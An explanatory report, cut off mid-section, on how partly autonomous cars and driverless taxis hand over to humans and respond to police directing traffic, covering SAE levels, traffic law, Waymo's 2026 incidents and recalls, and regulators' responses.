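# Human oversight of partly autonomous vehicles in unanticipated situations, such as police direction at accident scenes

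## What partly autonomous cars do and who takes over when they cannot go on

A partly autonomous car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself under the conditions its makers planned for, and relies on a person for the rest. That person may sit behind the wheel, either watching the road or doing something else such as answering e-mail, or may work at a screen in another city. Carmakers and taxi operators disagree about which arrangement is best. The disagreement matters mainly when the car meets a situation its designers did not foresee. The usual example is a police officer at a crash who waves traffic through against the lights.

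### The driving task and the operating domain

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, which engineers and lawyers call J3016. It defines six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). The question of human backup arises at Levels 2, 3 and 4, because the driver does the driving at lower levels and nobody yet sells a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere.

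SAE International calls the job of driving the "dynamic driving task". It covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching the vehicle and the road, and responding to what happens there. The definition in SAE's *J3016* (2016) leaves out strategic choices about whether, when and where to travel, so a passenger who types in a destination is not driving. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, treats anyone who has to pay attention as still driving, however much the car helps.

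The operating domain, called the "operational design domain" in J3016, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed a system. One system may work only in freeway traffic jams, another only in a particular neighbourhood in good weather. *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the level and the domain together as a promise that the developer makes to the public, which seems right, because neither means much alone. A shuttle that only circles one car park in sunshine can qualify as Level 4. The levels describe features, not whole cars. The same car can be at Level 3 on a motorway, Level 2 on the road that leads off it and Level 0 once the driver switches everything off, and the driver's duties change each time.

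Shanghai permits Level 3 trials only on clear days, at 80 km/h or less, and on roads without unexpected conditions such as road works, according to City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats*. The ban on unexpected conditions is hard to apply because they come into view only when the car is already driving towards them.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4 on the road

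At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road throughout and is responsible. The best-known example in late 2026 is Tesla's FSD (Supervised). *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026) reports that it had 1.74 million paying customers worldwide by the third quarter. The Dutch vehicle authority approved the system in April, classes it as driver assistance and holds the driver responsible. Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving.

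Hands-free driving does not by itself put a car above Level 2. BMW's motorway assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but it is still Level 2 because they must keep their eyes on the traffic. Level 2 systems now also work on busy city streets, where police direct traffic. Hogan, in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*, describes a 25-minute loop through downtown San Francisco in a Mercedes that can handle stoplights, pedestrians and construction zones while the person at the wheel legally remains the driver.

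At Level 3, an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is on, also takes over watching the road. The driver may look away but must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in UN and British rules). A current example is BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S, which operates near Beijing. According to People's Daily Online's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*, a blue indicator lights up on designated stretches of expressway, and the car then keeps to a single lane at up to 80 km/h. The driver may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the belt. If the car detects any of these violations, it issues a takeover request. By mid-October 2026 the fleet had covered more than 150,000 km, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

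A Level 3 driver has fewer duties than many people assume. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces SAE's list of them. The driver must be receptive to takeover requests and to vehicle failures that affect driving, respond to either in good time, and then decide whether and how to stop the car. The list does not include watching for hazards that the system has missed.

A Level 4 vehicle drives within set limits and must bring itself to a safe stop without help from an occupant. It may still prompt a person to drive, but only to complete the trip, whereas a Level 3 vehicle does so to keep the car safe. Waymo's driverless taxis are the main example of Level 4, with service in 15 US cities by November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The company had just added three neighbourhoods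 to a Los Angeles service area of 210 square miles, but still could not pick anyone up at the city's main airport.

A service area gives only a rough picture of an operating domain. The airport gap depends on talks with airport officials and is weak evidence of what the cars can do. Weather is closer to an engineering limit. In KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), the civil engineer Kara Kockelman suggests that mild weather may have helped draw both companies to Texas. Tesla had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles on the state's register in November.

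### Which Level 3 cars are still on sale

Very few cars offer Level 3 automation, and there may be none that a private buyer in Germany or the United States can order new. In February 2026, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* listed two brands offering it in Germany, BMW in the 7 Series and Mercedes in the S-Class and EQS. Both have since dropped it from the renewed models. BMW's own overview dates its Personal Pilot L3 from 2024 to mid-2026, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. The system worked only on approved stretches of German motorway, in slow traffic, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes had raised the limit of its Drive Pilot to 95 km/h in Germany before dropping the system.

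Mercedes's Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 system available to drivers in the United States. According to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, it worked only on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and it cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. The newest S-Class came to the country without it.

Regulation explains part of the retreat. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) notes that the UN rule for Level 3 now allows 130 km/h with automated lane changes, but that each country has to write it into national law and only a few, such as Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have done so. Still, German law permitted more than either carmaker sold. Cost and liability look like the bigger obstacles. The manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system drives, and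 buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that often switched itself off. The hardware is expensive partly because the car has to keep steering and braking after a fault, at least until a driver who was looking elsewhere takes over. Mercedes therefore gave Drive Pilot duplicate steering, brakes and power supply.

China is slowly moving the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 models, the Arcfox and a sedan from Changan, for use on designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing. A Changan manager told AFPBB News, in *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*, that only the pilot operators may run them, and that as of February 2026 consumers could book a ride but not buy the car. By October a second round of approvals was under way, according to *L3自动驾驶第二批准入试点进行中* (2026), which names Changan and BAIC as the two permit holders.

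Rambler's *В Китае стартовали продажи Voyah Taishan с автопилотом L3* reports that Dongfeng's Voyah brand is selling an SUV, the Taishan, as a Level 3 car. Without a permit of the kind that Changan and BAIC hold, that label describes what the maker believes the hardware can do and does not give the driver permission to look away from the road.

More systems are in development. BYD has a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Volkswagen is testing in Hefei and wants its technology ready by 2027. General Motors plans to offer eyes-off highway driving as early as 2028, first in an electric Cadillac, as EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving* reports. Accounts of Mercedes's plans conflict. Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that the company will skip Level 3 and go straight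 to Level 4 some time after 2030, while Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* cites managers who still plan a 130 km/h version of Drive Pilot but give no date.

For now, when a police officer signals a partly autonomous car to stop, the person in the driver's seat is almost certainly supervising a Level 2 system. Systems that rely on a takeover request are rare on the road, but several of the largest carmakers are still working towards them.

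### Three designs for human backup

The levels correspond to three ways of bringing a person in.

| Design | Who watches the road | When the system reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | The driver, throughout | The driver corrects or overrides the car at once, whether or not it gives a warning. |
| Driver on call (Level 3) | The automated driving system | The system issues a takeover request and drives on for several seconds while the driver returns to the task. |
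| No driver needed (Level 4) | The automated driving system | The vehicle stops safely by itself, or gets advice from remote staff and continues. |

In J3016, the "minimal risk condition" is the stable stopped state that a vehicle comes to when it cannot continue and nobody takes over. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a commentary on how ambiguous the term is, and critics also object that a car stopped in a live lane is itself a hazard. A Level 4 vehicle must always be able to reach this state on its own. Under SAE's 2016 text, a Level 3 system may be able to do the whole driving task within its domain but unable to handle every situation in which it has to give up the task, so it needs a person on call. Individual Level 3 cars can exceed that minimum. Drive Pilot, for example, had to be able to stop safely if the driver ignored a request to take over.

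Remote staff can help in two ways. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice while it keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. SAE added both terms to J3016 in 2021, and *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), an interview about the new edition, describes them as among the more important changes.

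The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving determines who is responsible for safety. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, discusses an industry guideline in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. On his reading, remote assistance carries no safety-critical duties, and the vehicle "retains full responsibility for safe operation". A remote assistant who gives poor advice, or none, should therefore do no worse than delay the passenger. Whether this holds in practice depends on how the remote staff work.

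### The officer at the crash

Two cars have collided on a two-lane road just before a junction with traffic lights, and the wrecks block one lane. A police officer holds back the oncoming cars with one raised hand and uses the other to wave the cars behind the wrecks across the solid centre line, along the wrong side of the road and past a red light. The first car waiting behind the wrecks is partly autonomous.

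To obey the officer's arm signal, the car has to break two rules that its software normally follows. If it waits for a green light, it blocks the traffic behind it. If it moves too early, or responds to a signal meant for someone else, it could hit an oncoming car or a firefighter on foot.

In a Level 2 car, the supervising driver must read the officer's signal and steer, brake or accelerate as directed, whether the car stays stopped at the red light or begins to creep forward. The driver must do this even without an alert, because Level 2 systems are not guaranteed to give one.

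With a driver on call, the system has to act first, either by following the officer correctly or by issuing a takeover request early enough to be useful. After a request, the driver, who may have been reading, has to look up, find the officer, work out which line of traffic the officer is waving on, and start driving in the seconds before the system can no longer continue. It is worse if the system classes the officer as an ordinary pedestrian and issues no request, because nobody in the car is required to be watching.

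This Level 3 version is hypothetical for now. Drive Pilot, Personal Pilot and the Arcfox work only on motorways and expressways, so their drivers would already have been driving on a two-lane road with traffic lights. But police also close lanes on motorways and wave cars onto the hard shoulder despite signs forbidding it. The two-lane example poses the same problem for the car and driver, and also applies to city taxis.

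When a vehicle needs no driver, its passengers have no duty to take over, and there may be no one on board. The vehicle must follow the officer's directions, stop safely or contact remote staff. A remote assistant might look at the camera images, confirm that the officer is waving this car on and approve a path over the centre line. The vehicle would still do the driving and would have to brake if an oncoming car ignored the officer's signal to stop.

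## What an officer directing traffic requires, and how vehicles have responded

In most countries, drivers must by law follow a police officer's hand signals, even if that means crossing a solid line or passing a red light. A driverless taxi has to do the same. In 2026, Waymo's taxis failed to do so so often, and in such public places, that the US road safety regulator demanded action from the whole industry and California closed its freeways to the company.

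### The duty to obey

The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), known as the Vienna Convention, commits its member states to keeping their rules of the road in line with it. Under Article 6, "Road-users shall promptly obey all instructions given by authorized officials directing traffic." The same article gives those instructions precedence over road signs, traffic lights, road markings and the general traffic rules, so a driver must follow an officer's signal even when it contradicts a red light. Officials directing traffic must also be easy to identify at a distance, by night as well as by day.

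Article 6 recommends that states write three gestures into their own law. An arm raised upright means stop, except for drivers who can no longer stop safely or who are already in the intersection. One or both arms stretched out sideways means stop for everyone whose path would cross the line of the arms, and for drivers in front of or behind the officer. A swinging red light means stop for the road users it is pointed at.

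All three gestures mean stop. The convention does not standardize the wave that sends cars around a wreck, so that signal depends on national law and the habits of individual officers. The convention also lets an officer who signals with outstretched arms lower them once the gesture is complete. The order still stands, so a driver must keep obeying a signal that is no longer visible, which matters a good deal for automated vehicles.

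The convention is less clear about how far drivers must obey an officer. It has no express rule for an instruction that would cause a collision, and Article 7 separately requires road users to avoid behaviour likely to endanger others. On a strict reading, the officer's instruction overrides that requirement too. Still, it is hard to imagine a court excusing a driver who hit a lorry in plain view on the grounds that an officer had waved them on.

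The United States is not a party to the convention, and each state writes its own rules. In California, section 2800 of the Vehicle Code makes it unlawful to willfully disobey a lawful order, signal or direction from a uniformed peace officer performing duties under the code. Section 21462 requires drivers to obey traffic lights unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise. The result is much the same as under Article 6, but "willfully" presupposes a person who can decide to disobey.

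The Vienna Convention also presupposes a person, since Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and the convention defines a driver as a person. A 2022 amendment, Article 34 bis, treats that requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national law. UN Regulation 157, the rule for Level 3 motorway systems, requires the active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. In a country that follows the convention, those rules include the duty to obey officials, so the system must obey them, at least on paper. Countries and states have set different rules on who is responsible when it does not.

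### Who answers for obedience at each level

At Level 2, the driver remains responsible for obeying the officer. At Level 3, the automated driving system becomes the driver while it is on, and the person in the seat becomes a "fallback-ready user", according to the California Highway Patrol's *Interaction with SAE Level 3 Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a bulletin for the state's traffic officers. The user may watch a video. Their duties are much the same as in J3016, except that the bulletin also requires them to hold a licence and stay in the seat.

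If such a car drives past an officer's raised hand without issuing a takeover request, the user has broken none of these duties. Under the bulletin, the vehicle should comply with the Vehicle Code within its operating domain, but citations for moving violations are left to the officer's professional judgement. The light that shows whether the system is on is inside the cabin, where an officer standing in the road may not see it. An officer who saw no sign that the system was on may cite the user. The user can respond with the system's log of when it was on and off, if they have one and choose to share it. Otherwise, the police generally need a warrant for the vehicle's data.

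Responsibility returns to the person once the car has requested help. A distracted user who ignores the request and lets the car stop in a traffic lane may be violating the rules against stopping on a freeway or impeding traffic. California's position is fairly definite on this point but rather vague about a car that fails to follow an officer's directions.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the gap. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. They lose this protection if they fail to take over within the time a transition demand allows. The company behind the system, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to a regulator, which can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. When nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator has separate duties. An officer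 at the roadside would benefit from not having to work out whom to blame, though the sanction would arrive long after the missed signal. The full scheme has yet to take effect, but Britain already asks applicants for driverless pilots to provide an incident management plan, including how first responders can work safely around a vehicle after an incident.

A Level 4 taxi may have no one on board. In the United States, police normally write a traffic ticket to the driver, and most state laws make no allowance for a car without one, according to the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police leaders (PERF, 2025). Some tickets can go to the registered owner. Waymo both owns and operates its taxis, so such a ticket would reach the operator. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

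### What the vehicle has to do

Police and researchers have tried to list the situations in which a driverless vehicle and an emergency crew meet. The COPS Office (2025), the community policing arm of the US Justice Department, summarises a white paper that it published with the International Association of Chiefs of Police and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI). The white paper covers vehicles that need no human driver, and the situations are these:

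- responding to an emergency
- conducting a traffic stop
- investigating an abandoned vehicle
- directing and controlling traffic
- stabilising a vehicle or freeing someone from it
- securing a crash scene

VTTI and its partners sort the contacts into direct (such as opening a door to reach a victim), informational (such as checking the registration) and indirect (such as hand signals, sirens and flashing lights). Directing traffic is an indirect contact. The officer can communicate with the vehicle only through its cameras and other sensors, and the vehicle's movement is usually the only response.

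The white paper draws on focus groups, interviews and a survey of 378 people from police and other first responder agencies. Officers in the focus groups doubted whether a vehicle would identify a person in the roadway as an officer and respond properly. One wanted to know which vehicles were automated and what they were meant to sense, in order to adapt their signals. Another thought that directing traffic might one day require standard equipment and movements. That could help at a planned road closure, but the first officer to arrive at a crash may have only a torch and their hands to signal with, and the human drivers in the queue also need to understand the signals.

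The French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility (DGITM, 2022) considers encounters with law enforcement officers an essential addition to the general driving scenarios that developers use to demonstrate safety.

"Directing traffic" is a single item on the VTTI list, but following an officer takes several steps:

1. Notice that someone is directing traffic, among the other people standing in or near the road.
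2. Establish that this person has the authority to do so.
3. Work out whether the signal is meant for this vehicle or for another line of traffic.
4. Read the signal as stop, go, turn back or follow a particular path.
5. Set aside the light, sign or marking that the signal overrides, while keeping to all the others.
6. Carry out the manoeuvre and watch for road users who are not obeying the officer.
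7. Keep to the instruction until the officer changes it or the vehicle has left the scene.

A vehicle can get most of these right and still cause a crash.

### Encounters with police

In an early case, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix came to a street that police had closed for a parade. A motorcycle officer dismounted and signalled the car to turn around, as described in *TikTok user @johnnyromano3 captures moment Waymo robotaxi is confused by traffic cop*. The car stood in the middle of the road while its passengers explained that they were not in control of it. Waymo said the car had pulled to the side "as desired" and then completed a multi-point turn out of the blocked lane within 90 seconds of the interaction.

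Nobody was harmed, and the passenger who filmed the scene gave the car some credit for having already turned around once to avoid the parade. The car reached the right result, but ninety seconds is a long time for an officer who needs the lane for an ambulance. Waymo's support staff phoned the passenger and stayed on the line for the rest of the trip, but the company did not make clear in its reply whether anyone advised the car, so it is uncertain how much of the solution was the car's own.

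On 8 May 2026, a Waymo taxi crashed at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. The taxi had stopped when one of them signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, cross traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the taxi moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a minor car-news site, but Reuters also reported, in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, that the taxi followed the officer's directions and that the collision came after something hid the officer.

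On this account, the car recognised the officer and read the signal correctly, but did not keep following the instruction once it could no longer see the signal. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention, an officer's order stays in force after the officer lowers their arms. In mid-September Waymo began sending out a software update to fix the fault, and it finished on 6 November. On 19 November it filed a recall covering the whole fleet. In the United States, a "recall" is the formal notice of a safety defect.

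The most widely seen case happened on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. California Highway Patrol cars were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that holds traffic back, so that crews could clear debris, and a driverless Waymo tried to get past them. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes several officers using their vehicles to block the taxi, one of them steering into its path, after which it stayed back with the other traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that the taxi briefly used the shoulder. When NBC Bay Area first reported the incident, Waymo had not answered the station's questions, and the Highway Patrol had not been in touch with the company about it.

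Officers on Interstate 280 gave the instruction through the position, lights and slow speed of their patrol cars across the lanes, without a hand signal. Human drivers who have never heard the term "traffic break" will usually understand that they should not overtake the police. One guess is that Waymo's system classed the patrol cars only as slow vehicles and treated the open shoulder as a way round them, but Waymo has not published an explanation of this incident.

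In early December 2025, a driverless vehicle in Los Angeles turned left at a corner where several police cars had stopped a truck after a pursuit, and drove within feet of a man whom officers had ordered to lie face down on the ground, as PERF recounts from NBC News footage. Police1 identifies the vehicle as a Waymo and adds that officers were holding the suspect at gunpoint. The police had given the car no instruction, but most human drivers would have taken the flashing lights and the man on the ground as a reason to stay away. To prevent a repeat, police forces now work with operators to geofence such areas, meaning to mark them on the vehicles' maps as places to avoid. Geofencing works for an incident that lasts an hour but is less useful in the first few minutes.

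Police in the cities with the most experience of these vehicles give mixed accounts. San Francisco's deputy police chief, Nicole Jones, told a PERF meeting that the arrangement was working but "not pain free". Austin's chief, Lisa Davis, was more critical, describing the vehicles' behaviour as opportunistic and saying that people who expect them to be very cautious are mistaken. PERF reports that the vehicles have trouble with emergency traffic, closed lanes, spoken instructions and hand signals.

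### Closed freeway lanes

Lane closures are a related problem. Cones and signs, often with workers and police nearby, override the map as an officer's directions do. Lane closures are also the best documented of these problems, because Waymo had to describe its failures in recall filings.

Waymo submitted the first filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on 17 June to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It covers all 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo stated that, under some circumstances, the vehicles could enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. The company attributed this to the system failing to recognise the zone, giving too much weight to avoiding some other freeway hazard, or both.

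A car that swerves between cones to avoid something else may have detected the cones but given them too low a priority, in which case better cameras would not fix the problem.

Waymo told NHTSA in an amended filing of 2 July that the new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher against other hazards and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. The software also responds better to emergency vehicles in such zones. In its operations, Waymo improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote assistance more scope once a car has driven into one. All affected vehicles had the software by 29 June.

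According to the amended filing, freeway driving resumed from 25 June, but Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported its return on 30 July after a two-month pause. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

The fix did not prevent further incidents. Waymo's second filing on closed lanes, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), lists more in the autumn, including three after another software update.

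| Date in 2026 | Vehicles entering closures | What Waymo or the state did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, which drove between cones | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. |
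| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents | Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three cars, which entered lanes marked off with cones | California banned driverless Waymos from its freeways on 11 November. |

Such events are more alarming to passengers and road workers than they appear in the filings. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, who was riding through San Francisco with his fiancée in May when their taxi drove into a construction zone and police chased it. He remembers signs, lights, police in the distance and the car speeding up. The taxi eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential area. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the autumn closures.

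### How the regulators responded

In an open letter of 8 July to developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system falls short of its task even when nothing in it has broken. He wanted to meet the developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and threatened enforcement against those that did not deal with significant safety concerns.

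No binding standard backs the letter yet. The accompanying NHTSA press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, mentions performance standards for automated vehicles and new safety guidance, both at the drafting stage. For now, the agency's main tool is the recall, which addresses problems after they occur.

California acted faster because it controls the permits. On 11 November its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the ban followed two incidents in particular. One was the attempt to pass the patrol cars on Interstate 280. In the other, a day earlier on 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The department cited an "imminent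 hazard to public safety" and noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action over similar incidents in May.

Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" in a statement quoted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The company still suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami, Austin and the two Californian areas, but kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

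The ban will last until Waymo shows that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has not published a standard for passing. Safety engineer Philip Koopman told The New York Times that regulators were being firmer than before and that he welcomed it, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He expects the loss of airport trips to hurt Waymo most.

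On 19 November Waymo filed its two new recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections under manual control. Each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, Rivers reports, the company was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping its taxis off freeways in the meantime. This restriction is effective, but it does not help on the city streets where the crash of 8 May happened and where officers direct traffic most often. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that more than 1,000 Waymos still work the surface streets of Los Angeles alone.

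### Are emergency scenes edge cases?

Morrison also wrote in his letter that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases". Waymo has leaned toward the opposite view, calling the November episodes isolated and attributing the closed-lane recall to unusual circumstances. This matters because a developer can reasonably leave a true edge case to a safe stop or a human helper, but has to design for an ordinary part of driving.

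An edge case here is a situation that is rare or unforeseen in the system's design and training. Emergency scenes have clearly been foreseen, since the Vienna Convention had rules for officers directing traffic before anyone sold an automated car, and VTTI and the French ministry both included such encounters in their lists for developers.

A private driver may meet an officer directing traffic only a few times a year, but a large fleet could meet many each week. Waymo told CBS News that it provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. If only one trip in 10,000 (a rate invented for illustration) passed an officer directing traffic, the fleet would meet about 50 a week, or 2,600 a year. The real rate would have to be tiny for such scenes to be rare for a fleet of this size.

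NHTSA therefore seems right about emergency scenes as a class, but the exact sequence on 8 May may well have been new to the system: an officer signaled stop, cross traffic hid the officer, and another vehicle came out from behind an obstruction. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, made a similar point about the freeway incidents. He told the television station KGO that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road and judge it in sophisticated ways, yet still often fail to understand the context. A developer cannot rehearse every combination, but it can be expected to build in the general rule that an order to stop still applies when the vehicle can no longer see the officer.

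The frequency of failure is much harder to establish. NHTSA's letter refers to "multiple instances" without giving a number. Waymo's filings on closed lanes report at least 24 entries between April and November, but not how many closures its cars passed correctly. Twenty-four failures would be alarming if the cars met 1,000 closures, but if they met 100,000, the record might compare well with that of human drivers, who also drive into roadworks by mistake. No one outside the company can say which total is closer, though Waymo presumably could, because its vehicles record their trips.

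The failures also came in clusters. Five of the Phoenix events fell on one day and the seven in the Bay Area on another. Three cars entered the same closure on US 101 on 5 November, and three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. If the US 101 cars are among the eight incidents in Waymo's autumn list, as seems likely, four days account for 18 of the 24 failures. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so the 24 failures probably involved far fewer distinct situations. But a road crew may still have to deal with several cars entering the same closure.

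The reports are also a skewed sample. The Interstate 280 incident became famous because passengers in another car filmed it, and the video drew more than 3.3 million views. People rarely post videos of a taxi waiting behind patrol cars. Some failures are also missing from the public record, because an officer who steps out of the way of a car that ignored a signal may never report it.

A useful count would include every time an officer, a closure or an emergency scene required a vehicle to change what it was doing. It would separate the cases the vehicle handled alone from those in which remote staff helped, and compare both with how human drivers performed at the same scenes. Comparisons of overall crash rates are not a substitute, because a car can ignore an officer without hitting anything.

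Nearly all of this evidence comes from Level 4 taxis. When a Level 2 car fails to respond to an officer, the driver normally brakes or steers, and the failure does not appear in recall filings or news reports. The scarcity of reports about Level 2 cars is therefore weak evidence that they respond to officers better than the taxis do.

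## Why following an instruction is harder than recognising an officer

The Waymo taxi that crashed on 8 May 2026 had recognised the officer and stopped, but it moved off once other traffic hid the officer. Machine learning is good at tasks like finding a person in uniform. Acting on what that person wants takes several more decisions, and published tests suggest that machines are much less reliable at these, although most used small or old models.

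### What a detector learns

A detector is software that finds and names objects in images from a car's sensors. Engineers first fix a list of classes, such as "car", "pedestrian" and "traffic cone". People then go through a large set of recordings, draw a box around every object on the list and label it. During training, the detector predicts boxes and gives each class a score, and a program adjusts the detector's internal numbers to reduce the difference between these predictions and the human labels. After enough rounds, the detector finds objects in new images, provided they resemble the examples. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) describes one widely used collection, nuScenes, which has 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, with 1.4 million labelled boxes in 23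 classes.

An object detector can have "police officer" as one of its classes. If people label enough images of officers, in enough uniforms and kinds of weather, the detector will find most officers. Without that class, it will probably label an officer as a pedestrian.

An instruction does not fit this scheme, because it is not an object that someone can draw a box around. The same raised palm can stop one line of cars and leave the next free to move. The gesture's meaning depends on which way the officer is facing, who else is in the road and what happened a few seconds earlier.

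Recordings of ordinary driving provide limited help in teaching a model to follow an officer's instructions. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, point out that an officer may wave cars forward while the light is green. A model cannot learn from such a recording whether the driver moved because of the officer or the light. Only scenes in which the two conflict can show which one the driver followed, and those are scarce.

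### Six decisions at the crash

At the crash described earlier, the officer holds back the oncoming cars with one hand and waves the queue around the wrecks with the other. The first car in the queue must determine six things.

The car has to work out who has authority. Besides the officer, a driver from one of the wrecks could be waving people past, and a firefighter could be beckoning to a colleague. A uniform is a good but incomplete clue. *Authorized Traffic Controller Hand Gesture Recognition for Situation-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mishra, Kim and colleagues, 2021) lists construction workers, military police and private traffic controllers among those a car may have to obey. It also lists South Korea's "best drivers", who are authorised volunteers, and the mannequins that some road crews put out.

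The car must also work out whom each gesture is for. The officer is making two signals at once, one to stop and one to go, and a car that confuses them will sit still while the officer waves it on. A human driver uses the officer's face, shoulders and eye contact to work out who is being addressed, often from some distance. The wave may also be meant for the first car only, or for the whole queue.

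The officer's wave indicates a path that no road marking shows. Here the path goes around the wrecks, on the wrong side of the road, and back into the proper lane beyond the junction. If there were a side street or car park entrance next to the wrecks, the same wave could mean "turn off here".

The officer permits the car only to pass the wrecks slowly while the way is clear. It may not drive at the road's normal speed, and it still has to brake for a firefighter who steps out from behind a wreck.

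It is hard to judge how long an instruction lasts, because permission to go can expire without a new signal, while an order to stop stands until someone lifts it. If an officer waves the car forward but it hesitates for ten seconds and an ambulance arrives, the wave is no longer a good reason to pull out.

Finally, the car must determine which ordinary rules the officer has suspended. Here these are the ban on crossing the solid line, the duty to keep to one side of the road and the red light at this junction. The car must still obey the red light at the next junction and give way to people on foot, so switching off its traffic-light rule entirely would be as wrong as refusing to move.

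If the car gets each of the six decisions right 97% of the time (a figure chosen for illustration) and the errors are independent, it would get all six right about 83% of the time (0.97⁶). Roughly one encounter in six would then include a mistake. To get all six right 97% of the time, the car would need to get each one right about 99.5% of the time.

These decisions are probably not independent, though. Darkness, smoke, distance or a lorry in the way can cause errors in several of them at once. Later decisions also depend on earlier ones, so a car that has picked the wrong person will then interpret the wrong gesture.

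If each of the six decisions is right 97% of the time, the chance of a faultless encounter is between 82%, if no two errors ever fall in the same encounter, and 97%, if they always fall together. Assuming independent errors gives 83%, which is close to the lower limit, so the true average is probably better. But the failures would be concentrated in the worst conditions. If smoke at night cut the accuracy of each decision to 85%, again an invented figure, and the remaining errors were independent, all six would be right only 38% of the time, so a car could do very well at daytime roadworks and still be unfit for a crash at night.

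The sum also treats all errors as equal. Reading "go" as "stop" holds up the queue, while reading "stop" as "go" can kill someone.

### Classifiers with a fixed list of gestures

Most researchers studying police signals treat the problem much like detection. They choose a short list of gestures, record people performing them and train a classifier to pick one from the list.

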